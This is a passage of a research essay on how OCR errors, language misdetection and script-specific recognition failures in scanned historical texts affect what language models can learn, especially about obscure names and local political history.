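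The supposed Pidgin is probably misread English, though this is an inference from the totals. Pidgin isn't among the thirty most common main languages of the volumes, so it can be the main language of at most 539, the number for Ukrainian, which ranks thirtieth. At average length, that many volumes would hold less than a quarter of the supposed Pidgin. Most of it must therefore be scattered through books mainly in other languages, as one would expect of damaged passages.

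The detector compares three-letter sequences with profiles of 414 languages. A garbled English paragraph could easily be closer to the profile for Pidgin than to the one for English, because Pidgin shares much of its vocabulary with English but spells it differently.

Other entries on the list are just as unlikely. The detector labeled 652 million tokens as Interlingua, an artificial language published in 1951, and 537 million as Mozarabic, the Romance speech of medieval Muslim Spain, which survives only in fragments. Together with the Pidgin, these come to more than twice the Arabic total.

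Common Corpus may have the same problem. It lists 1.4 billion tokens of Haitian Creole, more than it has of Turkish, and some of that could be French with OCR errors. Reading a few hundred of the passages in each case would show whether the language labels are right. Until someone does, a developer who selects text by detected language to represent Nigeria or Haiti may mostly be adding noise.

The mistake can also hide genuine text. Harvard's catalogue lists 1,150 volumes in Ottoman Turkish, the language of the government that ruled Homs and Hama during the food riots of 1910, but the detector labelled fewer than 540 volumes as Ottoman. It labelled 1,201 as Dari, the Persian of Afghanistan, which isn't among the thirty largest languages in the catalogue. Both languages used the Arabic script, so many of the "Dari" books are probably Ottoman. A developer who relied on the detector alone would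 miss more than half of the Ottoman books. Cargnelutti and colleagues advise users to check the detector's labels against the catalogue's.

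## Are errors worse for non-Latin scripts and for names?

In almost every test, OCR misreads names more often than ordinary words. The results for non-Latin scripts are mixed. On old documents, the best recent software reads Hindi and Bengali print more accurately than German or Finnish print. But one large test included more than a hundred less common scripts that no model could read, and officials once kept records in some of them.

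### What makes a script hard to read

Arabic letters join up, and most change shape with their position in a word. Several differ only in their dots. In the middle of a word, the letters for *b*, *t*, *th*, *n* and *y* are all one small tooth with dots above or below it, so a speck of dirt can turn one into another. The name Husayn differs from Hasan only by one extra tooth after the three teeth of the letter *s*. Urdu and many older Persian books use Nastaliq, a style in which words slope downwards and letters sit partly on top of each other. This makes it harder for software to detect where a letter ends and which letter a dot belongs to.

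In most Indian scripts, consonants with no vowel between them merge into one shape, called a conjunct, so a few dozen letters produce hundreds of shapes. But *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) found that current models can generally read conjuncts in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Diacritics, the small marks added to letters, can be harder. *Zero-shot OCR Accuracy of Low-Resourced Languages* (2025), which compares OCR systems on Sinhala and Tamil, lists them among the characters that the best systems most often got wrong.

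Chinese is hard for OCR because it has thousands of characters and older texts run in vertical columns from right to left. Models tend to replace rare characters with common ones. When Kargaran and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, the characters that appeared in each image, the share of Chinese sentences it read almost perfectly rose by more than 20 percentage points. The same hint made no difference for most scripts. These substitutions are a particular risk for Chinese personal names, some of which contain rare characters.

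Vietnamese, Yoruba and many other languages use Latin letters with extra marks, or diacritics, for tone or vowel quality. OCR software often gets the letter right and the mark wrong. *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR* (2026) measured these errors separately in archives in Lakota, a language of the US Great Plains. GLM-OCR, a small vision-language model, misread under 3% of the base letters but 85% of the diacritics. Its overall CER of 17% gives little idea of either figure. If the same thing happened with Yoruba, nearly every base letter would be correct, but words that differ only in their marks, such as those for "husband" and "hoe", could still be confused.

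OCR software can also turn an unfamiliar spelling into a familiar one. Bahnar, a language of Vietnam's Central Highlands, has the letter *ŏ*, which Vietnamese lacks. *Low-Resource Heuristics for Bahnaric Optical Character Recognition Improvement* (2026) shows an OCR engine with Vietnamese and English language models misreading "Nŏr" as "Nốr". Simple rules corrected the error because the engine made the same substitutions repeatedly.

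Whether a lost mark counts as an error depends on the language. Arabic writers normally leave out the marks for short vowels, so some benchmarks ignore them. *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* (2026) scored its systems with and without these marks, and their ranking hardly changed. But ignoring the marks in Yoruba would hide real mistakes.

Poor copies cause OCR errors in any script. Colonial files include faint carbon copies, and many typewriters had no keys for African letters. When Kargaran and colleagues simulated old paper, faded ink and low resolution, the scores of two models, GPT-4.1 and olmOCR-2, fell by 14% and 20% on Latin script. The scores fell by more points in the nine next most common scripts, such as Arabic and Devanagari.

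### Results on old documents

The broadest test on real historical pages comes from Stanford. Semnani, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CHURRO*, collected 99,491 pages with transcriptions, from the third century BC to the twentieth century AD, and trained a small vision-language model on most of them. They then tested their model, which they also call CHURRO, and many others on 30 pages for each language and type of document. The score is:

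similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer text

A perfect transcription scores 100%. The last column of the table uses the best output from any system for each page, so it is an upper limit for the software tested.

| Pages | CHURRO | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best output per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed Hindi | 94.6 | 93.2 | 97.5 |
| Printed Bengali | 70.9 | 94.5 | 95.4 |
| Printed English | 91.0 | 93.3 | 95.4 |
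| Printed German | 82.3 | 76.9 | 87.0 |
| Printed Finnish | 63.2 | 55.3 | 76.2 |
| Printed Chinese | 6.2 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| Handwritten English | 84.0 | 80.0 | 89.7 |
| Handwritten Arabic | 77.5 | 87.0 | 88.8 |
| Handwritten Chinese | 78.2 | 74.6 | 82.9 |
| Handwritten Turkish | 69.1 | 45.7 | 74.9 |
| Handwritten Portuguese | 52.9 | 45.9 | 57.8 |
| Handwritten Khmer | 25.7 | 24.6 | 32.9 |
| Handwritten Sanskrit | 21.5 | 15.8 | 26.1 |

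Latin script doesn't guarantee a good score. German and Finnish probably did badly partly because of Gothic type, and Portuguese handwriting scored well below Arabic. Thirty pages is a small sample, though, and some collections are harder than others. The table shows that the difference between collections can outweigh the difference between scripts, but not that Bengali is easier to read than German.

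Printed Chinese scored far below handwritten Chinese, which scored 82.9. Many of the printed pages were two-page newspaper spreads with vertical text, irregularly shaped articles and scattered Latin letters. The score penalises text in the wrong order, so software could recognise many characters correctly and still score close to zero. If that happened here, the names within each line may be more accurate than the score indicates. The result is also weak evidence of how well OCR handles the woodblock books that make up much of the earlier Chinese record.

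Training the general-purpose model Qwen 2.5 VL on historical pages to create CHURRO raised its score by 42 points on Turkish handwriting and 37 on Persian. The Turkish gain matters for the Ottoman provinces because the team, lacking a public dataset, transcribed Ottoman documents itself. Semnani and colleagues acknowledge that their collection has no language native to Africa.

*KITAB-Bench* (Heakl, Sohail and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test of OCR on Arabic, with 3,760 images of mostly modern text. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest character error rate (CER), 13%, and got 32% of words wrong. GPT-4o had a CER of 31% and got 55% of words wrong. Tesseract's CER was 54% in one table and 89% in another, and either would make its output nearly useless.

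Error rates vary widely around the averages. Gemini 2.0 Flash misread 1% of characters in one set of computer-generated images and 28% in a set of historical handwriting. On historical books it misread 5%, against GPT-4o's 41%. That set is the closest in the benchmark to an Arabic periodical like *al-Muqtabas*, but it had only ten images, far too few to settle how well OCR would read one. Heakl and colleagues note that historical manuscripts need better coverage. Newer models probably do better, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87% on the Stanford team's Arabic handwriting.

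### Scripts that models have barely seen

Kargaran and colleagues used computer fonts to make every image equally sharp, so that scripts would be easier to compare. They tested fourteen models on 158 of the 172 scripts in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character. Most scripts had 100 sentences or fewer. The table gives the percentage of sentences that a model transcribed with a CER of 5% or less.

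| Script | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | dots.ocr | PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 95 | 92 | 80 |
| Tamil | 99 | 88 | 98 |
| Devanagari | 94 | 90 | 1 |
| Chinese characters | 86 | 82 | 61 |
| Sinhala | 74 | 89 | 0 |
| Bengali | 63 | 73 | 29 |
| Arabic | 59 | 63 | 21 |
| Tibetan | 19 | 76 | 81 |

PaddleOCR read Tamil almost perfectly and Devanagari hardly at all, while Gemini could read Devanagari but struggled with Tibetan. That the models failed on different scripts suggests that the main cause was what each developer chose to train on, not the shapes of the letters. Arabic is a partial exception, because even the best models did poorly on it. They nearly always answered in Arabic script, so the difficulty was in telling similar letters apart and in the variety of languages that use the script.

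The paper reports that no model averaged above 7.7% on the 148 least common scripts. That headline average combines near-perfect results for Tamil with 103 scripts on which every model scored zero. Many of the 103 are ancient, but they also include Modi, which Maratha officials in western India used for records, and Buginese, the script of royal chronicles in Sulawesi. Every model also scored zero on two modern West African scripts, N'Ko and Adlam, and on Mongolian, though the Mongolian test was unfair because the images showed this vertical script horizontally.

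On average across the scripts, 68% of the models' answers for these pages were in the wrong script and only 6% were empty. N'Ko mostly came out as Arabic or Latin letters, and Modi as Devanagari or Thai. Text in the wrong script is worse for a training corpus than ordinary garbling. A language detector could label invented Devanagari as Hindi, and a quality filter might then accept it, although nobody has tested this.

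For most of the 103 scripts, this benchmark seems to be the only one. It leaves out fourteen Unicode scripts. It included only one font for the typical low-resource script, so nobody has a comparable error rate for real pages of Modi or Buginese, with their stains and individual handwriting. Ancient Yi and Dongba, both from southwestern China, have datasets of single characters but not of running text. According to *What Can Low Resource Languages Learn From Each Other?* (2026), two recent resources for Indian scripts, Mozhi-LR and IndicVisionBench, were not publicly available.

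A script that general models can't read may still be easy for a model to learn. *Adapting TrOCR for Printed Tigrinya Text Recognition* (2026) trained an existing text-recognition model on Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia that uses the Ethiopic script. The model read 97.2% of 5,000 printed samples without a mistake. Of the 140 failures, 54 involved digits or mixed scripts, which is a problem for reading dates.

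Moore and Lauren (2026), in *Syllable- and Word-Level Evaluation of Tibetan OCR*, did something similar for Tibetan on a laptop. Their best model had a CER of 0.2% on modern type, 1.3% on woodblock prints, and 2.4% and 4.7% on two styles of handwriting. They gave it lines already cropped from the page, so it avoided the layout problems that ruined the OCR of the Chinese newspapers. Even so, the results suggest much of the gap between scripts comes from missing training data, which people can supply.

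### Comparing error rates between languages

The same error rate can mean different things in different languages. Tibetan marks the end of each syllable but not of each word, so its word error rate (WER) depends on how a program divides the text into words. Moore and Lauren used three programs to divide their best model's transcriptions of woodblock prints and got WERs of 4%, 11% and 29%, although the 29% figure came from a smaller sample. Chinese, Thai and Khmer also lack spaces between words.

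Word error rate (WER) can exaggerate OCR errors in many African languages. In Bantu languages such as Luganda and Shona, a single word can contain the subject, tense, object and verb. *WAXAL* (2026), a collection of African speech recordings, notes that one wrong sound makes the whole word count as an error. One wrong letter has the same effect in OCR. A WER of 30% in Shona may therefore reflect fewer misread letters than the same rate in English.

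### Names and numbers

In *Measuring Mass Text Digitization Quality and Usefulness*, Tanner, Muñoz and Ros (2009) compared OCR accuracy for names and other words in the British Library's digitised newspapers. They sampled about 1% of two million nineteenth-century pages. Typists copied 100 words from each of two clear areas on a page, and the team checked the OCR text against these copies. The study also reported results for the Burney Collection of seventeenth- and eighteenth-century newspapers.

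| Share that OCR got right | Nineteenth-century papers | Burney Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 83.6% | 75.6% |
| All words | 78.0% | 65.0% |
| Words except about 150 very common ones | 68.4% | 48.4% |
| Capitalised words among these | 63.4% | 47.4% |
| Numbers | 64.1% | 59.3% |

In the nineteenth-century papers, leaving out words like "the" and "he" lowered accuracy by about 10 points, and looking only at capitalised words lowered it by another 5. Most of the gap is therefore between very common words and all others. OCR reads names somewhat less accurately still, which Tanner and colleagues suggest may be partly because dictionaries lack some of them. The gap for capitalised words almost disappears in the Burney papers, possibly because printers then capitalised many ordinary nouns too. OCR also misread more than a third of the numbers, which include dates. The team chose clear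 areas to test, so accuracy on whole pages must have been lower.

Newer software has the same weakness. In the Uruguayan files, Mariño and colleagues found that CER was consistently higher for names, dates, places and identity numbers than for the whole text. With every program, dates and places generally came out better than people's names and identity numbers. Semnani and colleagues noticed that the small errors in their results often fell on proper names. One model turned "Suso" into "Süss", an equally plausible German name.

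Some of the best evidence from a non-Latin script comes from Tibetan. Moore and Lauren used a language model to label the parts of speech and the names in both the correct text and the OCR text. On one handwriting style, with a CER of about 2.4%, agreement between the two sets of labels was 0.88 to 0.90 for parts of speech, where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.59 to 0.60 for names. The model may be inconsistent even on clean text, so OCR may not explain the whole loss. The names also included titles of works, which can be long. Still, names did worse than parts of speech in 30 of the 36 comparisons.

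### The chance that a name survives

Part of the reason is simply length. A name survives intact only if OCR reads every character correctly. If the CER is *c*, each character has a chance of about 1 − *c* of being right. If errors are independent, the chance for a name of *n* characters is:

P(intact) = (1 − c)ⁿ

The name of Li Hongzhang, the Qing statesman who negotiated peace with Japan in 1895, has 11 letters in its modern Latin spelling and three characters in Chinese, 李鴻章. The 16.4% column uses the error rate that Tanner and colleagues found in nineteenth-century newspapers.

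| | c = 2.4% | c = 10% | c = 16.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-letter word | 89% | 59% | 41% |
| Li Hongzhang (11 letters) | 77% | 31% | 14% |
| 李鴻章 (3 characters) | 93% | 73% | 58% |

A character error rate of 10% would put at least one error in more than two-thirds of the mentions of Li's full name in Latin letters. Far fewer mentions in Chinese characters would contain an error at the same rate, but each error may do more harm. Readers can often guess a name with one wrong letter, whereas one wrong character in three may give them a different person's name.

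Real errors depart from the formula because they cluster in certain words. At a CER of 16.4%, the formula predicts that 41% of five-letter words are read correctly. Tanner and colleagues found that 78% of all words were, and 63% of capitalised ones. All the wrong characters were in the remaining 22% of words, so as many as three-quarters of the characters in those words may have been wrong.

How strongly errors cluster depends on the software and the documents. Moore and Lauren's two most accurate models made about half their character errors in the worst tenth of lines. The least accurate kind of model spread its errors almost evenly, with 15% in the worst tenth. *Enriching Historical Records* (2025), a study of Dutch records, found that errors were spread evenly across words in some volumes and concentrated in certain words in others. In one of its examples, the city name "Leiden" came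 out as "Lden".

When errors cluster, a name that appears once is more likely to be read correctly. Suppose OCR misreads 82% of the characters in a faded strip that covers a tenth of the page, and 2% everywhere else. The average CER is still 10%, but an 11-letter name is now read correctly 72% of the time instead of 31%. However, repetition protects a name less. If an article mentions the name ten times and errors are independent, the chance that at least one mention is read correctly is 98%. If the whole article is as likely as any other text to lie in the faded strip, the chance falls to 90%, because all ten mentions would be misread together.

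The formula also assumes that the CER is the same for names as for other text. In the Uruguayan files it was higher for names, so the formula underestimates their risk of error.

### One person, several spellings

Even with perfect OCR, non-European names would still be a problem because writers wrote them in many ways. English newspapers of the 1890s usually used "Li Hung Chang", and French newspapers had their own versions. The Algerian leader who fought the French in the 1830s and 1840s appears as Abd-el-Kader, Abd al-Qadir and Abdelkader. Sun Yat-sen, the first president of the Chinese republic, is called Sun Zhongshan in most modern Chinese writing and signed his name Sun Wen.

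Spelling variants and OCR errors worsen each other's effects. Suppose a corpus mentions an official 20 times, divided equally among four spellings of 11 letters each. At a CER of 10% with independent errors, OCR would get the name entirely right in about six mentions, or one or two for each spelling. "Li Hung Chang" and "Li Hongzhang" are three edits apart, ignoring capitals, so software that allows for one or two OCR errors won't match them. Accepting more distant matches would bring in other people, especially where many people share a surname.

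As with common misreadings, a language model may learn that two spellings refer to the same person if it sees both often, as it would for Li and Sun. But if three colonial clerks each spelled a district chief's name differently, the name may appear too rarely for the model to connect the spellings, and it could treat him as three people.

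## Does noisy text change what a model learns?

OCR errors could harm a language model in two ways. They could make training less efficient, so that a developer needs more computing power to reach the same result. They could also remove facts completely. If a page reads "M. de Siisseî" where the governor's name should be, extra training on the same text won't recover the name. Experiments suggest that the loss of efficiency can be large, but the evidence on lost facts is mostly indirect.

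### The talkie experiment

The most direct experiment comes from the makers of talkie, the history language model trained on English from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe training models on different versions of the same old texts. People had transcribed one version, and ordinary OCR software had produced another. Levine and colleagues also cleaned the OCR text with regular expressions, which are simple rules for finding and replacing patterns of characters. For the same amount of computing power, or compute, they report these levels of "learning efficiency":

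| Training text | Learning efficiency |
|---|---|
| Human transcription | 100% |
| OCR text after rule-based cleaning | 68% (rounded to 70% in the post) |
| Raw OCR text | 30% |

This is a large effect, but Levine and colleagues announced it in a blog post that doesn't name the 63 tests they averaged over, give the size of the models, or explain how they calculated efficiency. They write that raw OCR gave 30% of the "performance", which probably doesn't mean 30% of the test score. If a model trained on clean text got 60% on a four-option multiple-choice test, 30% of that would be 18%, which is worse than guessing.

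The figure more likely compares either the compute each model needs to reach the same score or the points it scores above chance. If it compares compute, a model trained on raw OCR needs about 3.3 times as much as one trained on human transcriptions, and a model trained on cleaned OCR needs about 1.5 times as much. If the same ratios held for talkie's whole corpus of 260 billion tokens, it would be equivalent to about 78 billion tokens of human transcriptions as raw OCR, and about 177 billion after cleaning.

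Levine and colleagues show a page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* full of stray carets and quotation marks, where the Emerald City has become the "Emerald Cit4". Simple rules can delete clutter like the carets, but they usually can't recover a misread name. Since such rules more than doubled the efficiency, much of the loss probably came from clutter. The remaining 32 points could come from misread words, clutter the rules missed, or both.

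Levine and colleagues don't report factual recall separately for the three versions. Their closest test compares talkie with a "modern twin", an identical model trained on modern web pages with the same compute. The two performed similarly on language understanding and arithmetic, but talkie did worse on knowledge. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor OCR and the different subject matter of old books both contribute to the remaining gap. The comparison can't separate these causes because the twin's training text differed in both respects.

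They promised to publish more detail in the following months, but in August 2026 Cargnelutti and colleagues were still citing the April post. Later tests of talkie by other researchers did not vary OCR quality, so they can't confirm the 30% figure. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, found talkie fairly weak at writing its own answers, though it beat other open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o at writing passages that might have appeared in a given historical setting. Luo and colleagues compared how well talkie, their own TypewriterLM and other history models predict text, but those models also differ in size and training data.

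Better OCR software would not automatically solve the problem. Levine and colleagues found that vision-language models sometimes inserted modern facts into the old texts, so they are building their own OCR system. In a harmless case from the Boston newspapers, shown by Cargnelutti and colleagues, the model filled in letters missing from an advertisement for storage rooms, almost certainly correctly. It would have had much less information for filling in the name of an obscure official.

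### Small models in four languages

Todorov and Colavizza (2022), in *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models*, studied what models learn about words by extending van Strien and colleagues' Word2Vec experiment to six kinds of small model and four languages. They trained each model from scratch twice, once on OCR text and once on the corrected version.

| Language | Text, millions of characters | Character error rate | Word error rate |
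|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.7 | 29% | 54% |
| English | 6.6 | 8% | 15% |
| French | 10.6 | 6% | 19% |
| German | 15.9 | 24% | 81% |

(The German error rates cover only the 17% of documents in which the two versions lined up.)

They then checked whether the two versions of a model agreed on which words are most alike. For each word, they listed the *k* words that each version placed closest to it:

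overlap = number of words on both lists / *k*

If the vocabulary has 1,000 words and the lists contain the closest 1%, each list has ten words. If the lists share five words, the overlap is 0.5.

The models diverged more where the OCR was worse. The best French models overlapped by more than 80% on the closest 5% of words. The German models reached that level only when the lists included the closest 55% of all words, and at that length two unrelated models would overlap by about 55% by chance.

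Simple models, which mostly count or predict neighbouring words, generally held up better than BERT and ALBERT, two small models built on the transformer design that today's chatbots also use. The exception was German, which had very bad OCR but also the most text, so more text may help a transformer cope with noise. Todorov and Colavizza leave this question to further experiments, though adding Australian newspapers to the English texts didn't change their results.

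The method probably understates the damage to names. For the simpler models, Todorov and Colavizza dropped every word that occurred fewer than five times in a version, and they compared all the models only on words that remained in both versions. If OCR garbled a governor's name in most places, the name would be left out of the comparison. The overlap score also can't show whether a model learned anything false.

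### How often a model has to see a fact

How well a model learns a fact depends heavily on how often the fact is repeated in its training text, which matters for judging whether noise removes facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2022) counted the documents in a model's pretraining corpus that were relevant to each question in a trivia test. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

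That correlation could also arise because questions about famous things are easier. To test this, Kandpal and colleagues retrained a model without the relevant documents for some questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many such documents. This is good evidence that the original model's knowledge came from those documents.

Newer models know far more than BLOOM, but the pattern persists. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Some topics had millions of publications and others fewer than 50. Software then checked how well the details of 8,913 references matched real publications. The results fit this formula:

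quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in the model, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The function σ maps the sum onto an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Model size and topic size together explained 60% of the variation among the 16 models in the main analysis, and 74 to 94% within a single family of models.

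In the middle of the curve, ten times as many works on a topic raised quality by about 0.08, while making a model in the Llama family ten times larger raised it by about 0.22. By this estimate, a model a little over twice as large can make up for a topic having a tenth as much literature. The estimate fails at the bottom of the curve, where the smallest models just produced made-up references in the right format. The figures are only a rough guide for political history, because Smith and colleagues counted publications rather than training documents, and a list of references is a different kind of knowledge from a list of governors.

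*LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts during pretraining by counting mentions of the people and things involved, even where the wording differed. Models both learned and forgot facts throughout, and how often a fact appeared did not fully explain which ones they kept. When a fact appeared during training also seemed to matter, and the forms in which the text mentioned its subject may have mattered too. If the forms do matter, models might learn less about an official whose name colonial clerks spelled several ways.

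In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), researchers trained existing models further on documents about particular subjects, such as countries and cities. The models briefly improved on subjects that were common in their original training text, then got worse again. They learned little or nothing about rare ones. A small Llama model trained on the same documents for 100 rounds kept getting better at predicting the text, but its recall of the facts peaked after three to five rounds and then collapsed. How well a model predicts text is therefore a poor guide to how many facts it can recall, yet most experiments on noise measure only prediction.

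*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) seriously challenges the idea that models never store rare facts. It tested separately whether recent models had stored a fact and whether they could recall it when asked. The models had stored rare facts nearly as often as popular ones, with a gap of only 5 percentage points between the most and least popular fifths. The gap in recall was much wider. If this holds for political history, a model may already contain more of it than its answers suggest, and OCR noise would be less to blame for its poor answers.

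I doubt that it holds for the most obscure events, though this is a guess about how the test was built.

Even the least popular fifth of a set of test questions may concern things that many web pages mention, unlike a district officer who appears in two newspapers. The same paper also found that models have more trouble recalling a fact when a question is worded differently from the text that contained it in training. Colonial newspapers use phrases like "the Governor returned yesterday", which are very different from the questions people type into a chatbot.

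Models get some facts wrong because the relevant text is missing from their training corpus. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how a model's developers investigated its wrong answers. They used search to find web pages that answered the questions, checked whether those pages were in the corpus, and confirmed in training experiments that adding them raised the model's factual scores. They now treat factual web pages as a separate part of the corpus and rely on search for rare facts. As a reason to fix gaps during pretraining, they cite research showing that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly in later stages of training, and that repeatedly training them on new facts can make them invent more false information.

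### How junk crowds out knowledge

Noise could also make a model worse at learning facts that OCR read perfectly, if the model trains on junk instead. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with invented biographies, so that they knew exactly which facts each model had seen and how often. A typical biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work.

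Allen-Zhu and Li measured knowledge in bits. A birth date in their data was one of 67,200 possibilities, so storing it takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times, usually in different wordings, stored about 2 bits per parameter, so a birth date takes up about eight parameters. Models trained on each fact only 100 times stored about half as much. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters could store more knowledge than they estimate English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain combined. A modern model therefore probably has room for every governor of every colony, but its training data may not mention each one often enough for the model to learn about them.

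Allen-Zhu and Li then mixed the useful biographies with junk, which made up seven-eighths of the training text. The junk was biographies of 100 million other people, so many that a model almost never saw the same one twice. The table compares how much useful knowledge these models could store with how much a model could store if it saw each useful fact 100 times and no junk.

| Times the model saw each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts |
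|---|---|
| 100 | 20 times lower |
| 300 | 3 times lower |
| 600 | 1.5 times lower |
| 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |

The two kinds of harm are linked here. The junk deleted no useful facts, and the model still learned most of them with enough training. But the 1,000-exposure run took 80 times as much training as the run without junk, and a developer who can't train that long ends up with a model that lacks the facts.

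The harmful junk consisted of plausible facts that each appeared about once. When Allen-Zhu and Li instead filled the same share of the text with a thousand people's biographies, repeated many times, the junk did no harm. OCR errors in names may resemble the harmful kind, since each misreading of "Fellowes" looks like the name of another person whom the corpus mentions once or twice. This is only an analogy, because the experiment included no misspellings, and few corpora are seven-eighths junk of this kind.

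Allen-Zhu and Li also found a simple remedy. They put a special marker at the start of every useful biography, much as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" at the start of each Wikipedia page. With 100 exposures, this cut the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The model learned that the marked text was worth remembering without being told what the marker meant. Labeling archives in this way might help a model learn from well-transcribed collections, but it might also teach the model to neglect badly transcribed ones, including the facts that OCR read correctly.

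### Why some experiments find noise nearly harmless

Other researchers have added large amounts of noise to training text with little effect. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained models the size of GPT-2 on web text mixed with strings of random tokens. The models' average prediction error on clean text rose by 0.2% when noise made up 5% of the training text, and by about 1% when it made up 20%. On four text classification tests, a simple classifier built on the model averaged 71.2% when the model was trained without noise and 71.3% when it was trained with 20% noise.

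In their mathematical explanation for this, Ru and colleagues assume that no passage of noise could also occur as clean text. This is reasonable for strings of random tokens, which a model can learn to recognise and predict badly while leaving its predictions about ordinary text almost unchanged. But OCR errors may be different. A sentence with one wrong digit in its date begins exactly like the correct sentence, so the model can't treat it as a separate kind of text.

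Their tests also couldn't have detected lost facts, because judging whether a film review is positive doesn't require knowing who governed New Caledonia. Even on these simple tasks, a model's skill at predicting text was an unreliable guide to its performance. Ru and colleagues trained one model with 5% noise drawn mainly from a narrow range of tokens. It predicted clean text better than the model trained with 5% fully random noise, but scored about 1.4 points lower on classifying text.

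Noise can also do much more harm than Ru and colleagues found. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens drawn from a set of only five. In some runs, training failed: the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose sharply and stayed high. This happened more often when the set of noise tokens was smaller and when the model had more layers. Training a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters failed in 15% of runs when 5% of the tokens were noise. None of the models failed without noise.

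This doesn't contradict Allen-Zhu and Li's finding about repeated biographies, because a model can learn to predict a repeated biography but not a random sequence of five tokens. OCR can produce text somewhat like this noise. When Kumaresan and colleagues ran an OCR model on Tamil textbooks and library books, the model got stuck in long repetitions on worksheet pages, and 12% of the pages took up about 70% of the computing time. They cut off the repeated text. A failed training run is expensive but hard to miss, so the developer can clean the corpus and start again.

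Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, found a drop in performance between these extremes. They replaced some of the training text with random tokens and tested how well a one-billion-parameter model predicted the last word of a passage. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, rose from 114 with clean text to 160 with 15% noise. That is an increase in loss of about half a bit per token.

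A short warm-up before training offset much of the damage from noise. Guo and colleagues first trained the model on 65 million tokens of artificial sequences that contained patterns but no language. The model then needed up to 49% less ordinary text to predict equally well. With the warm-up, a model trained on text with 15% noise had a perplexity of 94, which was better than that of a model trained on clean text without the warm-up. Models without the warm-up increasingly used noisy tokens to predict other noisy tokens, which wasted some of their training. Changing the training method can therefore partly replace cleaning clutter from the text, but it can't restore a name that OCR has misread.

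Random tokens may also be a poor stand-in for OCR errors because of how models split words. A tokenizer might store "founded" as one token but break "foundcd" into three. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) found that changing a single character disturbs the token sequence far more than dropping a whole word. The models in the study read damaged text but were not trained on it. Very different models got worse at nearly the same rate when words were missing, but at different rates when characters were wrong. Results on one model's tolerance of misspellings may therefore not apply to another.

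The amount of damage also varies between collections. *Wieszcz-XIX* ran four simple tests on each word in its collection of old Polish text, such as whether the word had a digit attached to a letter or no vowels. The tests flagged 1.83% of the words in scanned texts and 0.26% in texts that people had transcribed. The paper uses the difference, 1.57 percentage points, as its estimate of OCR damage. That is far below the noise levels in most of these experiments and the level suggested by the page from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*.

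But such tests miss errors that don't match the patterns they check for. In the invented misreading of the sentence about *Eko Akete*, they would catch "EkoAkete" because it has a capital after a lowercase letter. They would miss the wrong year and "foundcd", which has vowels and no odd symbols.

None of these studies trained matching models on OCR text and clean text and then tested them on people whom the corpus mentions only a few times. That experiment would measure how much knowledge of these people a model loses to OCR errors, which is the loss that matters most for local political history. Without it, any estimate of that loss depends on assumptions.

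### From printed mentions to usable ones

A rough calculation shows how losses at different stages combine. Suppose that newspapers printed a certain number of mentions of an event, and that a mention is useful to a model only if someone scanned the page, the quality filter kept it, and OCR got the key name right:

usable mentions = printed mentions × share scanned × share kept by filters × share with the name legible

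All the inputs below are assumptions. The shares in the fourth row come from the formula for the chance that a name survives, using a five-letter name in clean print and an 11-letter name in poor print.

| | Famous event | Local event |
|---|---|---|
| Printed mentions | 5,000 | 50 |
| Share scanned | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Share kept by filters | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Share with the name legible | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Usable mentions | about 2,400 | about 1.6 |

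Newspapers printed 100 times as many mentions of the famous event as of the less famous one, but the corpus contains about 1,500 times as many usable mentions. Scanning widens the gap by a factor of 3, filtering by 1.8 and misread names by 2.9, which multiply to make it about 15 times wider.

The calculation doesn't favour either transcription or selection as the main cause, partly because the filter belongs to both. If it drops pages because OCR garbled them, better OCR would also get more pages through. For the local event, the possible improvements would be:

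- Scanning every page, with the same OCR and filter, would give about 8 usable mentions.
- Perfect OCR on the pages already scanned would give 9, if the filter then kept 90% of them.
- Doing both would give 45.

The number of mentions that get through also varies a lot by chance around the average of 1.6. If each of the 50 mentions has the same independent chance of getting through, there is a 21% chance that none does and a better than even chance that at most one does. The risk of losing all of them is probably higher in practice, because the mentions are likely to be in only a few newspapers, and a library that skips one of those newspapers loses every mention in it.

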